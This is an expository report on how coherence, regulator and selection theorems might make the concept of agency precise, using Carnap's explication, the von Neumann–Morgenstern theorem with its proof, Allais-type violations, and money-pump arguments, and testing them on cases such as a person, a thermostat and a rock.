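# Coherence theorems, regulator theorems and selection theorems as accounts of agency

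## What it means to make the concept of agency precise

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is roughly something that acts to bring about certain outcomes. People are the standard example. Most observers would also count a chess program, some would count a bacterium that swims toward food, and hardly anyone would count a rock. No agreed definition accounts for these judgments, and writers on the subject often cite mathematical theorems in place of one. According to coherence theorems, if a system's choices meet certain conditions, one can describe them as maximizing expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to regulator theorems, a system that keeps some quantity steady must in some sense model what it regulates. Selection theorems concern the structure that systems will have if evolution, training or a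 market selects them for good performance.

A theorem applies only to concepts with exact definitions, and "agent" has none. Before a theorem could explain why a person is an agent and a rock is not, someone would have to replace the vague concept with a precise one. How much we then learn about agents from the theorem depends on how good the replacement is.

### Carnap's method of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such a replacement an explication. He called the vague concept the explicandum and the precise one the explicatum. His fullest account of explication opens *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

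Carnap wanted a vague concept clarified before anyone defined it, and De Benedetto (2023) notes that this meant stating some positive and negative instances of it. Someone explicating "salt", for example, might first say that they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts, and only then define it as sodium chloride. Carnap complained that philosophers tend to skip this step and immediately start answering questions such as "What is life?" or "What is causality?" It is easy to do the same with "What is an agent?" In this report, "agent" does not refer to estate agents or cleaning agents, or to a person who acts on another's behalf in the legal sense.

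An adequate explicatum has to meet four requirements:

1. Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowable.
2. Exactness: explicit rules, such as a definition, fix its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps in stating general truths, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
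4. Simplicity: this matters least, and mostly serves to choose between candidates that are otherwise about equal.

Carnap illustrated the trade-offs with the word "fish". It once meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people were right to apply it to whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, a cold-blooded vertebrate that breathes through gills, which Carnap labelled *piscis* to keep the two apart. On his account, the zoologists changed a rule of language rather than correcting a mistake about whales. They had a factual reason to change it, because animals that live in water have little else in common, whereas many general statements hold of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. They could have defined an equally exact but wider concept that included whales, which would have been closer to ordinary speech but less useful. The International Astronomical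 Union made a comparable choice in 2006, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts. The Union's definition of "planet" requires a body to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excludes Pluto and keeps the other eight.

Carnap's other main example is heat. "Warm" sorts things into classes, "warmer" compares them, and "temperature" gives them numbers. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same reading. People now conclude that they misjudged the room, not that the thermometer is wrong. Temperature matches the sensation in most cases, and when the two differ, we trust the thermometer. It also distinguishes bodies whose difference in warmth is too small to feel. We give temperature this priority because it figures in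 so many laws. Carnap also warned that psychologists sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test and later dropped it because they had found no laws that connected it with anything else.

A good explication of agency might exclude some things that people now call agents, as zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. It might instead replace the yes-or-no question of whether something is an agent with a comparison, so that a bacterium is more of an agent than a rock and less of one than a person.

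A single vague word can also need two precise replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his treatment of "confirmation" as an example. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* absolutely if the probability of *H* given *E* exceeds some threshold, and incrementally if *E* makes *H* more probable. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 percent to 10 percent confirms it incrementally but, if the threshold is one half, not absolutely. If we conflate the two senses, a few plausible principles appear to prove that every statement confirms every other. "Agent" may be ambiguous in a similar way, referring either to how a thing behaves or to how it works inside.

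Carnap held that because the concept being explicated is vague, it makes little sense to ask whether an explication is correct. One can ask only how satisfactory it is, and the criteria for that may conflict. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict, and that fruitfulness was probably the more important of the two for Carnap. Peter Strawson objected that a philosopher who replaces an ordinary concept with a scientific one has not solved the original problem but has chosen "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems are products of imprecise language and disappear once the language improves. That reply is persuasive when the problem does disappear. It helps less with agency, because the puzzle is partly about particular things. Someone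 who wants to know what distinguishes a bacterium from a rock can fairly object to a definition that treats them alike.

### Computability, a case where theorems helped

Computation is an example of a concept that mathematicians successfully made precise. They had long had an informal idea of an effective procedure, meaning one that a person could carry out with pencil and paper by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed an exact replacement based on the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another. In the same year Alan Turing proposed another, an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of instructions. Although the two proposals look very different, Turing proved that they pick out exactly the same functions.

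The new concept also let mathematicians prove that some problems have no computational solution. Suppose, as in the standard argument, that a program *H* could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. One could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p*, uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input, and then runs forever if *p* would stop and stops if *p* would run forever. When given its own text, *D* stops if and only if it does not stop, so *H* cannot exist. The proof covers every possible program, and nobody could have carried it out while "procedure" had only an informal meaning. Church and Turing each used reasoning of this general kind to show that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable.

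Neither result proves the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing's definition captures the informal idea of an effective procedure. Because that idea is informal, a proof in the usual sense cannot settle the thesis. The theorems supported it indirectly. Two researchers who began from such different pictures were unlikely to have arrived at the same class of functions by accident, so their agreement is evidence of similarity in Carnap's sense. The impossibility proofs clearly show the definition's fruitfulness, another of Carnap's criteria.

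### What a theorem can contribute

A theorem can help define a concept, though it is not itself a definition. Sometimes it supplies the defining condition. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post from a research project on agency, notes that people found this a highly convincing reason to adopt the measure. The hope there is that an equally intuitive criterion of successful behaviour will single out one kind of agent. A theorem may also show that conditions that looked different are equivalent, as with computability by Turing machines and by the lambda calculus, or that a condition has consequences worth knowing, such as the existence of undecidable problems.

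Carnap insisted that axioms need an interpretation. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic use the terms "0", "number" and "successor", and they imply the ordinary formulas of arithmetic. But infinitely many different collections of objects satisfy the axioms, and the axioms alone provide no way to check that a hand has five fingers. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had to add definitions that connect numbers with counting. Theorems about agency also need an interpretation. An axiom about preferences is mathematically exact, but we can apply it to a bacterium only after deciding what the bacterium's options are and which of its movements count as choosing one.

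The direction of a theorem also matters. Suppose a theorem proves that every system that performs well across many environments contains a model of its world. A world model is then necessary for good performance, but it may not be sufficient for performing well or for being an agent. Similarly, a backbone is necessary for being a fish but not sufficient, since horses have backbones too. A definition needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so a theorem that proves only one direction cannot define agency by itself.

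### Describing behaviour and describing structure

Some theorems conclude only that a certain description fits a system's choices. Expected utility is the main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act leads to that outcome:

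EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* | *A*) · U(*o*)

An act with an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 8. Someone's choices fit expected utility maximization if we can find probabilities P and utilities U that always give the chosen act the highest expected utility, whether or not those numbers exist anywhere in the chooser.

In the AI Alignment Forum post *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) noted that one can work backwards from the prices of options on a stock to the probabilities those prices imply, and that many coherence theorems do much the same with the trade-offs an agent accepts. For example, if a contract that pays $100 if a share ends the month above $50 trades at $30, the price implies a 30 percent probability of that outcome, leaving aside interest and traders' dislike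 of risk. No trader has to believe that figure. It is an as-if representation, which means that it fits the behaviour without implying that anything inside the system corresponds to it.

A structural claim goes further and concerns what a system contains or computes. The working hypothesis in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is that an agent has a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module that finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system has these parts. In the post's example, a system that always follows the left-hand wall gets through every maze without loops, without needing a map or a plan.

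### Six test cases

Carnap's demand for positive and negative instances suggests a way to compare the theorems, which is to try each of them on the same few systems. These six will do:

- A person. This is the clearest case of an agent, but an awkward one for any definition based on expected utility, since the theory makes faulty predictions about people's decisions in many real situations.
- A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to.
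- An *E. coli* cell swimming toward sugar. The cell alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, and so it drifts toward the source.
- A thermostat, which turns a heater on below a set temperature and off above it.
- A lookup table: a list that pairs every possible sequence of inputs with an output.
- A rock.

The lookup table example separates behaviour from structure. In principle, a table could reproduce every move of the chess program without searching, so a theorem whose conditions concern only behaviour would apply equally to both. But the table would be enormous. If a system receives one of two signals at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences after a hundred steps, or about 10³⁰, and the table needs a row for each. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a 2025 post by Alfred Harwood, points out that even the most efficiently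 encoded table grows with the number of entries, while a program that computes the answers can stay short. A theorem that limits the system's size could therefore exclude the table.

Excluding rocks from the concept of agency is harder than it looks. A reader commenting on the essay *On expected utility part 1* argued that utility maximization is about the consistency of decisions, not the process behind them. On this view, a rock is rationally pursuing a preference to sit still, because it never does anything inconsistent with that preference. There is nothing wrong with this as an as-if representation, but it is useless because the same description fits anything that just sits there.

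In a comment under his 2021 post, Wentworth asked what the world model and utility function of an *E. coli* cell would be, and remarked that some answers would make the whole model trivial. He wanted to know in what sense the cell, unlike a rock, approximates a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer, meaning one that also revises its probabilities in the light of evidence, and he wanted the answer to have "nontrivial and correct implications". Wentworth thought that coherence theorems show how to find such an answer, though he called the existing ones "pretty weak". The theorems give conditions, and a system that meets them has particular utilities and a particular world model. One such condition is Pareto optimality, which means that no available change would improve one thing the agent cares about without making another worse. The difficulty is that a rock easily meets any condition on its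 choices if it has only one option, and whether it has more than one is a matter of interpretation that the mathematics doesn't settle.

Three questions apply to each theorem below. The first is what it assumes. *Selection Theorems*, which sets out Wentworth's research program, notes that such results typically assume some parts of the description of an agent, often implicitly, and derive the rest. The second is what it derives, especially whether the conclusion is an as-if representation or a structural claim. The third is which of the six test cases satisfy its conditions. If all six do, the theorem does not distinguish agents from other things, and if the person does not, it excludes an obvious example of an agent.

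## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented the best-known coherence theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and published the proof in the second edition (1947). They showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

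### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem starts from a fixed, finite set of outcomes. These can be anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include a banana, a new car, a million dollars and death. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Getting a banana for certain is also a lottery, with all of the probability on one outcome. In a summary of the theorem on the AI Alignment Forum, Demski counts each outcome as a gamble, along with any probability distribution over a finite set of gambles, so complicated gambles can be built from simpler ones. If *A* and *B* are lotteries, then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* is the lottery that yields *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise.

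Only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. If the prize for winning a coin toss is a second toss for a banana, the whole gamble is the same lottery as a 25 percent chance of a banana. This already excludes an agent who enjoys the suspense of two tosses, unless we include the suspense in the outcome.

Write *A* ≽ *B* if the agent prefers *A* to *B* or is indifferent between them, *A* ≻ *B* if it strictly prefers *A*, and *A* ~ *B* if it is indifferent. The axioms are:

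1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*.
2. Transitivity: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
3. Continuity: if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, then there is some probability *p* for which *B* ~ *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*.
4. Independence: for any lottery *C* and any probability *p* greater than 0, *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two dollars to one dollar and one dollar to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra dollar. Independence means that a part two lotteries have in common doesn't affect which is better. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". The theorem assumes these axioms, and money-pump arguments are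 meant to show why an agent should obey them.

### The theorem and its proof

A preference relation on lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries *A* and *B*,

*A* ≽ *B* if and only if EU(*A*) ≥ EU(*B*),

where EU(*A*) is the expected utility of *A*, calculated from *u*. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *u* then "represents" the preferences.

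The axioms follow easily from the utility function. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two numbers are comparable and the order of numbers is transitive. The expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities: EU(*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*) = *p*EU(*A*) + (1 − *p*)EU(*C*). Independence holds because mixing *A* and *B* with the same *C* multiplies both expected utilities by *p* and adds the same amount to each, which doesn't change which is larger. Continuity holds because a weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them.

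The other direction is harder to prove. Since the set of outcomes is finite, completeness and transitivity imply that there is a best outcome *b* and a worst outcome *w*. If the agent is indifferent between *b* and *w*, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome the same utility. Otherwise the proof has four steps.

1. A greater chance of the best outcome is better. Compare a 70 percent chance of *b* with a 60 percent chance, where the alternative is *w* in both cases. The two lotteries differ only in a 10 percent share of the probability, which goes to *b* in one and to *w* in the other. By independence, the agent prefers the 70 percent chance.
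2. Calibrate each outcome. By continuity, for every outcome *o* there is a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between *o* and a lottery that yields *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise. By step 1 there is only one such *p*. Let *u*(*o*) be that number, so that *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0.
3. Substitute. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery *A* with its equivalent gamble between *b* and *w*, and the agent will be indifferent to the change. The only final prizes are now *b* and *w*, and the total probability of *b* is EU(*A*).
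4. Compare. Every lottery is equivalent to some chance of *b*, and the agent prefers larger chances. So *A* ≽ *B* exactly when EU(*A*) ≥ EU(*B*).

Utility in this proof is itself a probability, namely the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for *o*.

Other utility functions represent the same preferences, but they differ from *u* only in their unit and zero point. If *v* is one of them, it must give *o* and its equivalent gamble the same value, because the agent is indifferent between them. So *v*(*o*) = [*v*(*b*) − *v*(*w*)]*u*(*o*) + *v*(*w*). This is a positive affine transformation of *u*, meaning that it has the form *a* · *u*(*o*) + *c* with *a* greater than 0. Every such transformation of *u* also gives the same ranking of lotteries.

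### A worked example

Suppose there are only three outcomes: the best, the worst and a middle one, *M*. The agent is indifferent between *M* and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst. If we set *u*(best) = 1 and *u*(worst) = 0, then *u*(*M*) = 0.6.

Now take a lottery *L* with probability 0.3 of the best outcome, 0.5 of *M* and 0.2 of the worst:

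EU(*L*) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

The agent must be indifferent between *L* and *M*. Replacing *M* inside *L* with its equivalent gamble adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the chance of the best outcome. This brings the total to 0.6, which is the chance that the agent considers equivalent to *M*.

If we multiply every utility by 100 and subtract 40, the best outcome is worth 60, *M* is worth 20 and the worst is worth −40. *L* then has an expected utility of 18 + 10 − 8 = 20, still the same as *M*. Squaring the original utilities keeps the three outcomes in the same order but breaks the equality. *M* is worth 0.36, while *L* is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, so the squared utilities wrongly imply that the agent prefers *L*.

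The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of this. With a 60 percent chance of rain, a walker assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as on their order.

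These gaps represent a person's preferences between gambles and need not measure pleasure or satisfaction. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utilities, meaning that more than their order matters, had any normative significance. The statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Someone who is indifferent between $50 and a 60 percent chance of $100 has a utility of 0.6 for $50 on a scale from $0 to $100. That could be because the second $50 matters less to them than the first, or because they dislike risk, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two. We also can't compare one person's utility of 10 with another's, because we could rescale either person's numbers without changing their preferences.

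### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that no utility function can represent. Imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The prizes are in dollars:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | 1 million | 5 million | 0 |
| 2A | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
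| 2B | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A guarantees a million dollars, and prefer 2B to 2A, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times larger. But 1A and 1B pay the same amount on tickets 1 to 89, and so do 2A and 2B. On the other eleven tickets, 1A is identical to 2A and 1B is identical to 2B. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers 1A to 1B to prefer 2A to 2B.

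Comparing expected utilities leads to the same conclusion. Preferring 1A to 1B means that 0.11*u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*(5 million) + 0.01*u*(0), and preferring 2B to 2A means that it is less.

Savage himself first made the Allais choices, which the axioms exclude, but changed his mind after writing the problem out as a table of tickets. Many people don't change theirs. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) cites experiments in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found reliable violations of this type, and others in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people habitually violate transitivity too. One can make the Allais choices consistent with the axioms by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", but then the axioms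 exclude much less.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the lotteries come with known probabilities. Savage's theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The agent has preferences between acts, and the outcome of an act depends on the state of the world. Suppose she prefers $100 to nothing. If she would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if it rains than one that pays $100 if it snows, then by Savage's definition she considers rain more likely than snow. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function matches all such comparisons, and together with a utility function it represents her preferences. To prove this, he had to assume that she has preferences over a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it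 in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes found this implausible. For example, if one of the outcomes is total bliss for everyone, some act has to bring it about even in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

The statistician Abraham Wald derived probabilities in another way in the 1940s. His complete class theorem takes the utilities as given and requires only that the agent avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. If there are finitely many states and the agent can randomize between strategies, then every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Suppose a rain bet pays 10 in rain and 0 in sun, a sun bet pays the reverse, and a safe bet pays 4 in either. Tossing a coin to choose between the rain bet and the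 sun bet gives an average of 5 whatever the weather, so the safe bet is dominated, and no probability of rain makes it the best choice. If the safe bet pays 6 instead, nothing dominates it, and it is the best choice at any probability of rain between 40 and 60 percent. As this example shows, the theorem guarantees that some probabilities fit an undominated strategy, but these probabilities usually aren't unique. Conversely, a strategy that maximizes expected utility is never dominated if every state has a positive probability.

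### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy a set of axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. Whether any particular agent satisfies the axioms is an empirical question. Even an agent that satisfies them need not calculate utilities, since the theorem shows only that its preferences can be represented as if it did. The theorem also doesn't specify the outcomes, which someone has to choose before there are any lotteries to rank.

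The theorem also takes the agent as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" for an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. The theorem needs only a preference relation, not this capacity, and anyone can assign a preference relation to anything.

The four axioms can hold for a rock and fail for a person, the clearest example of an agent among the six test cases. If we take the rock to be indifferent between all lotteries, it satisfies the axioms, and a constant utility function represents its preferences. A person often can choose between lotteries, but a person who makes the Allais choices violates independence. The thermostat and the *E. coli* cell lack most of the preferences that completeness requires. A thermostat, for example, never has to choose between a certain 18 degrees and a coin toss between 15 and 21, so we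 would have to make up its preferences for such pairs. Any utility function that fits the chess program also fits the lookup table that copies its moves.

### Whether the utilities are real

Many philosophers have wanted the theorem to establish more than an equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting a formulation by Lyle Zynda (2000), sets out a common argument that rational people have probabilistic beliefs and prefer acts with higher expected utility. Its premises are that the axioms are requirements of rationality, that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, and that anyone who can be represented this way really is one. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's prove only the second premise. The third, which the encyclopedia calls the Reality Condition, needs a separate defence.

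Meacham and Weisberg argue that an agent need not have the beliefs and desires that the theorem represents it as having. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximizer, is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his mind. Such a mind may be psychologically impossible, but that would be a fact of psychology, and someone who relies on it is adding an assumption to the theorem.

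There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, since many other formulas rank the options in the same way. One is exp(EU), or *e* raised to the power of the expected utility. The exponential function always increases, so the option with the highest expected utility also has the highest exp(EU). The earlier example squared each outcome's utility before averaging, whereas here we transform the average itself. If we define *w*(*o*) = exp(*u*(*o*)), then exp(EU) is the weighted geometric mean of *w*, which we get by raising each *w*(*o*) to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An agent who maximizes the ordinary average of *u* therefore also maximizes the geometric mean of *w*, and no choice it could make would be evidence for one description over the other.

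We can do the same with beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, and certainty with infinity. A probability of 0 becomes −1, one half becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 8. These numbers break all the laws of probability, since they can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add up as probabilities do. But they put events in the same order of likelihood as the original probabilities, and with a suitably altered decision rule they fit the same preferences.

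Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only notational variants, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. On Zynda's view, as Meacham and Weisberg present it, all representations of the same preferences describe the same state of mind, and only the features they share are real. There is then a fact about whether someone considers rain more likely than snow, but not about whether she considers it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because magnitudes of belief appear to explain things that the order alone does not. People hardly need to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien, presumably because those two probabilities are so close.

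Zynda's criterion also gives different results with different theorems. In Savage's theorem, all the representations that use probabilities agree about which events are likelier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey adopted, two pairs of probability and utility functions can represent the same preferences but disagree about which of two propositions is likelier. If only shared features are real, then even some comparisons of likelihood are not real in Jeffrey's setting.

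A realist could concede all this and offer the theorem's probabilities and utilities as an explication, in Carnap's sense, of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg test this proposal against Carnap's four criteria. They find the new concepts simple and exact, but neither similar enough to the old ones nor fruitful. The concepts apply only to people who satisfy the axioms, which people generally don't, so most people would have no beliefs or desires in the new sense. Anyone who does have them maximizes expected utility by definition, so recommending that they do so would give them no guidance about how they ought to choose.

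Their argument about similarity is convincing for human beliefs and desires, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that people come close to satisfying the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that an approximation is interesting only if no equally abstract theory does better, and that several do, including cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility theories, which fit the experimental evidence more closely. They acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour.

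### The case for the as-if reading

We can accept all these objections and still keep the theorem if we give up the Reality Condition. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, expected utility maximization is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not a decision procedure itself. On this reading, neither Holmes's blow to the head nor the geometric mean undermines the theorem. Two formulas that always recommend the same option are equally good as-if representations, and we can use whichever is more convenient.

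Meacham and Weisberg reply that this retreat makes the theorem pointless. If the conclusion is only that people ought to act as if they maximized expected utility, it just restates the argument's assumption that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a justification, because someone who doubts the independence axiom gets no new reason to accept it.

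The theorem is still useful for prediction. Dekel and Lipman (2021) argue that positive economic theory, which describes behaviour rather than prescribing it, aims at prediction and understanding, and they judge representation theorems by those aims. In the worked example, the three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries, and the axioms alone only constrain how an agent ranks them. But once we know that the agent considers *M* equivalent to a 60 percent chance of the best outcome, we can predict its choice between any two of those lotteries. With *n* outcomes, *n* − 2 such measurements are enough once we have identified the best and the worst. The representation also makes it easier to find out what the axioms exclude. For example, two lines of algebra show that the Allais choices are inconsistent with them. The utility function adds no information to the axioms, but the same is true of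 any theorem and its premises, and theorems such as the equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus are still useful.

The rival theories that Meacham and Weisberg cite often predict people's choices better than expected utility theory does, so a defence based on prediction works best for systems whose choices come closer to satisfying the axioms. Even perfect predictions of a machine's choices would not show whether it adds up weighted utilities or multiplies powers of them.

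## Money-pump arguments and incomplete preferences

Money-pump arguments are meant to give agents a reason to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. If someone could pump any agent that violates an axiom, and no competent agent would let that happen, then competent agents satisfy the axioms, and we can represent them as maximizing expected utility.

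Philosophers usually conclude from such pumps that rationality requires the axioms. Some writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms. That prediction needs extra support, because an agent could have irrational preferences that never lead it to a loss.

### The cyclic pump

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends these arguments for every axiom except continuity. In one example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If *A*, *B* and *C* are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*.

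Suppose she has *A*, and a trader charges one cent for each exchange:

| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* | *C* | 1 cent |
| 2 | *C* | *B* | 2 cents |
| 3 | *B* | *A* | 3 cents |

She prefers the new cup each time, so she accepts all three offers. She then has the cup she started with and three cents less. A thousand rounds would cost her $30. The example assumes that she prefers each new cup enough to pay a cent for it.

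This pump fails if she knows which offers are coming. She can then use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back to the present. She knows that if she holds *B*, she will pay for *A*, so accepting the second offer would leave her with *A* and three cents less. She would rather stop at *C* with one cent less, which she also prefers to keeping *A*. She therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

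The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that foresight does not stop, provided that the exploiter is persistent. But that pump depends on a doubtful assumption, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent has to trust her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson's book contains a pump that avoids this problem. The coffee drinker again has *A*, and she knows that the trader will make up to three offers:

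1. She can pay one cent to keep *A* and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange *A* for *B*.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange *A* for *C*.

At the third offer she would take *C*, which she prefers to *A*. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting *C*, so she would take *B*. Refusing the first means getting *B*, and she prefers *A* minus a cent to *B*. She pays the cent, although she could have kept *A* without paying by refusing all three offers. If small changes in her wealth don't alter her preferences, a longer version of the scheme can cost her over a million dollars.

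### The premises of the argument

Gustafsson lists what the argument assumes. In plainer terms, the premises are:

1. Someone could make these offers, however unlikely it is that anyone will.
2. The agent knows the whole sequence in advance. An exploiter with better information can profit even from a rational agent.
3. The agent chooses by backward induction.
4. Only the options still open to the agent matter to its choice. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
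5. If the agent prefers one thing to another, it would still prefer it at some small cost.
6. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
7. If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The last premise lets Gustafsson set aside the question of how often people meet exploiters. He argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to end up in. He also states that the argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. Anyone who wants to predict how competent agents will behave needs to show that they are useful, and so can't rely on this premise.

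### Resolute choice

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. A resolute coffee drinker could plan to refuse all three offers. When the trader offers her *C*, she keeps *A* even though she prefers *C*, and she loses nothing. Rabinowicz considers resolute choice as an alternative to backward induction and accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser.

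Resolute choice violates separability, since the agent's earlier plan affects what she does later. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post by a reader of Gustafsson's book, makes the related objection that the agents in these arguments don't look at the full sequence of choices. The objection is fair against the first pump, which works only on someone who treats each choice as her last. In the second pump, the agent considers the whole sequence but still disregards the options she has already turned down.

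Gustafsson defends separability by comparing options that are no longer available to sunk costs. He argues that they shouldn't matter to a choice between the options that remain. This is plausible as a claim about rationality, but it doesn't show that competent agents follow separability. The resolute coffee drinker ends up a cent richer than the one who uses backward induction, and someone designing a trading machine might well prefer the resolute version.

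However, a resolute agent has to act against a preference it still has, by keeping *A* when it would rather have *C*. If it does this reliably, it avoids the money pump by acting much as an agent without cyclic preferences would.

### Independence, transitivity and continuity

Gustafsson illustrates the pump for independence with another example. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she might get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence. A one-in-three chance of $3 million is the same as a two-in-three chance of the coin toss, so the second pair of gambles is the first pair with the same one-in-three chance of nothing added to each.

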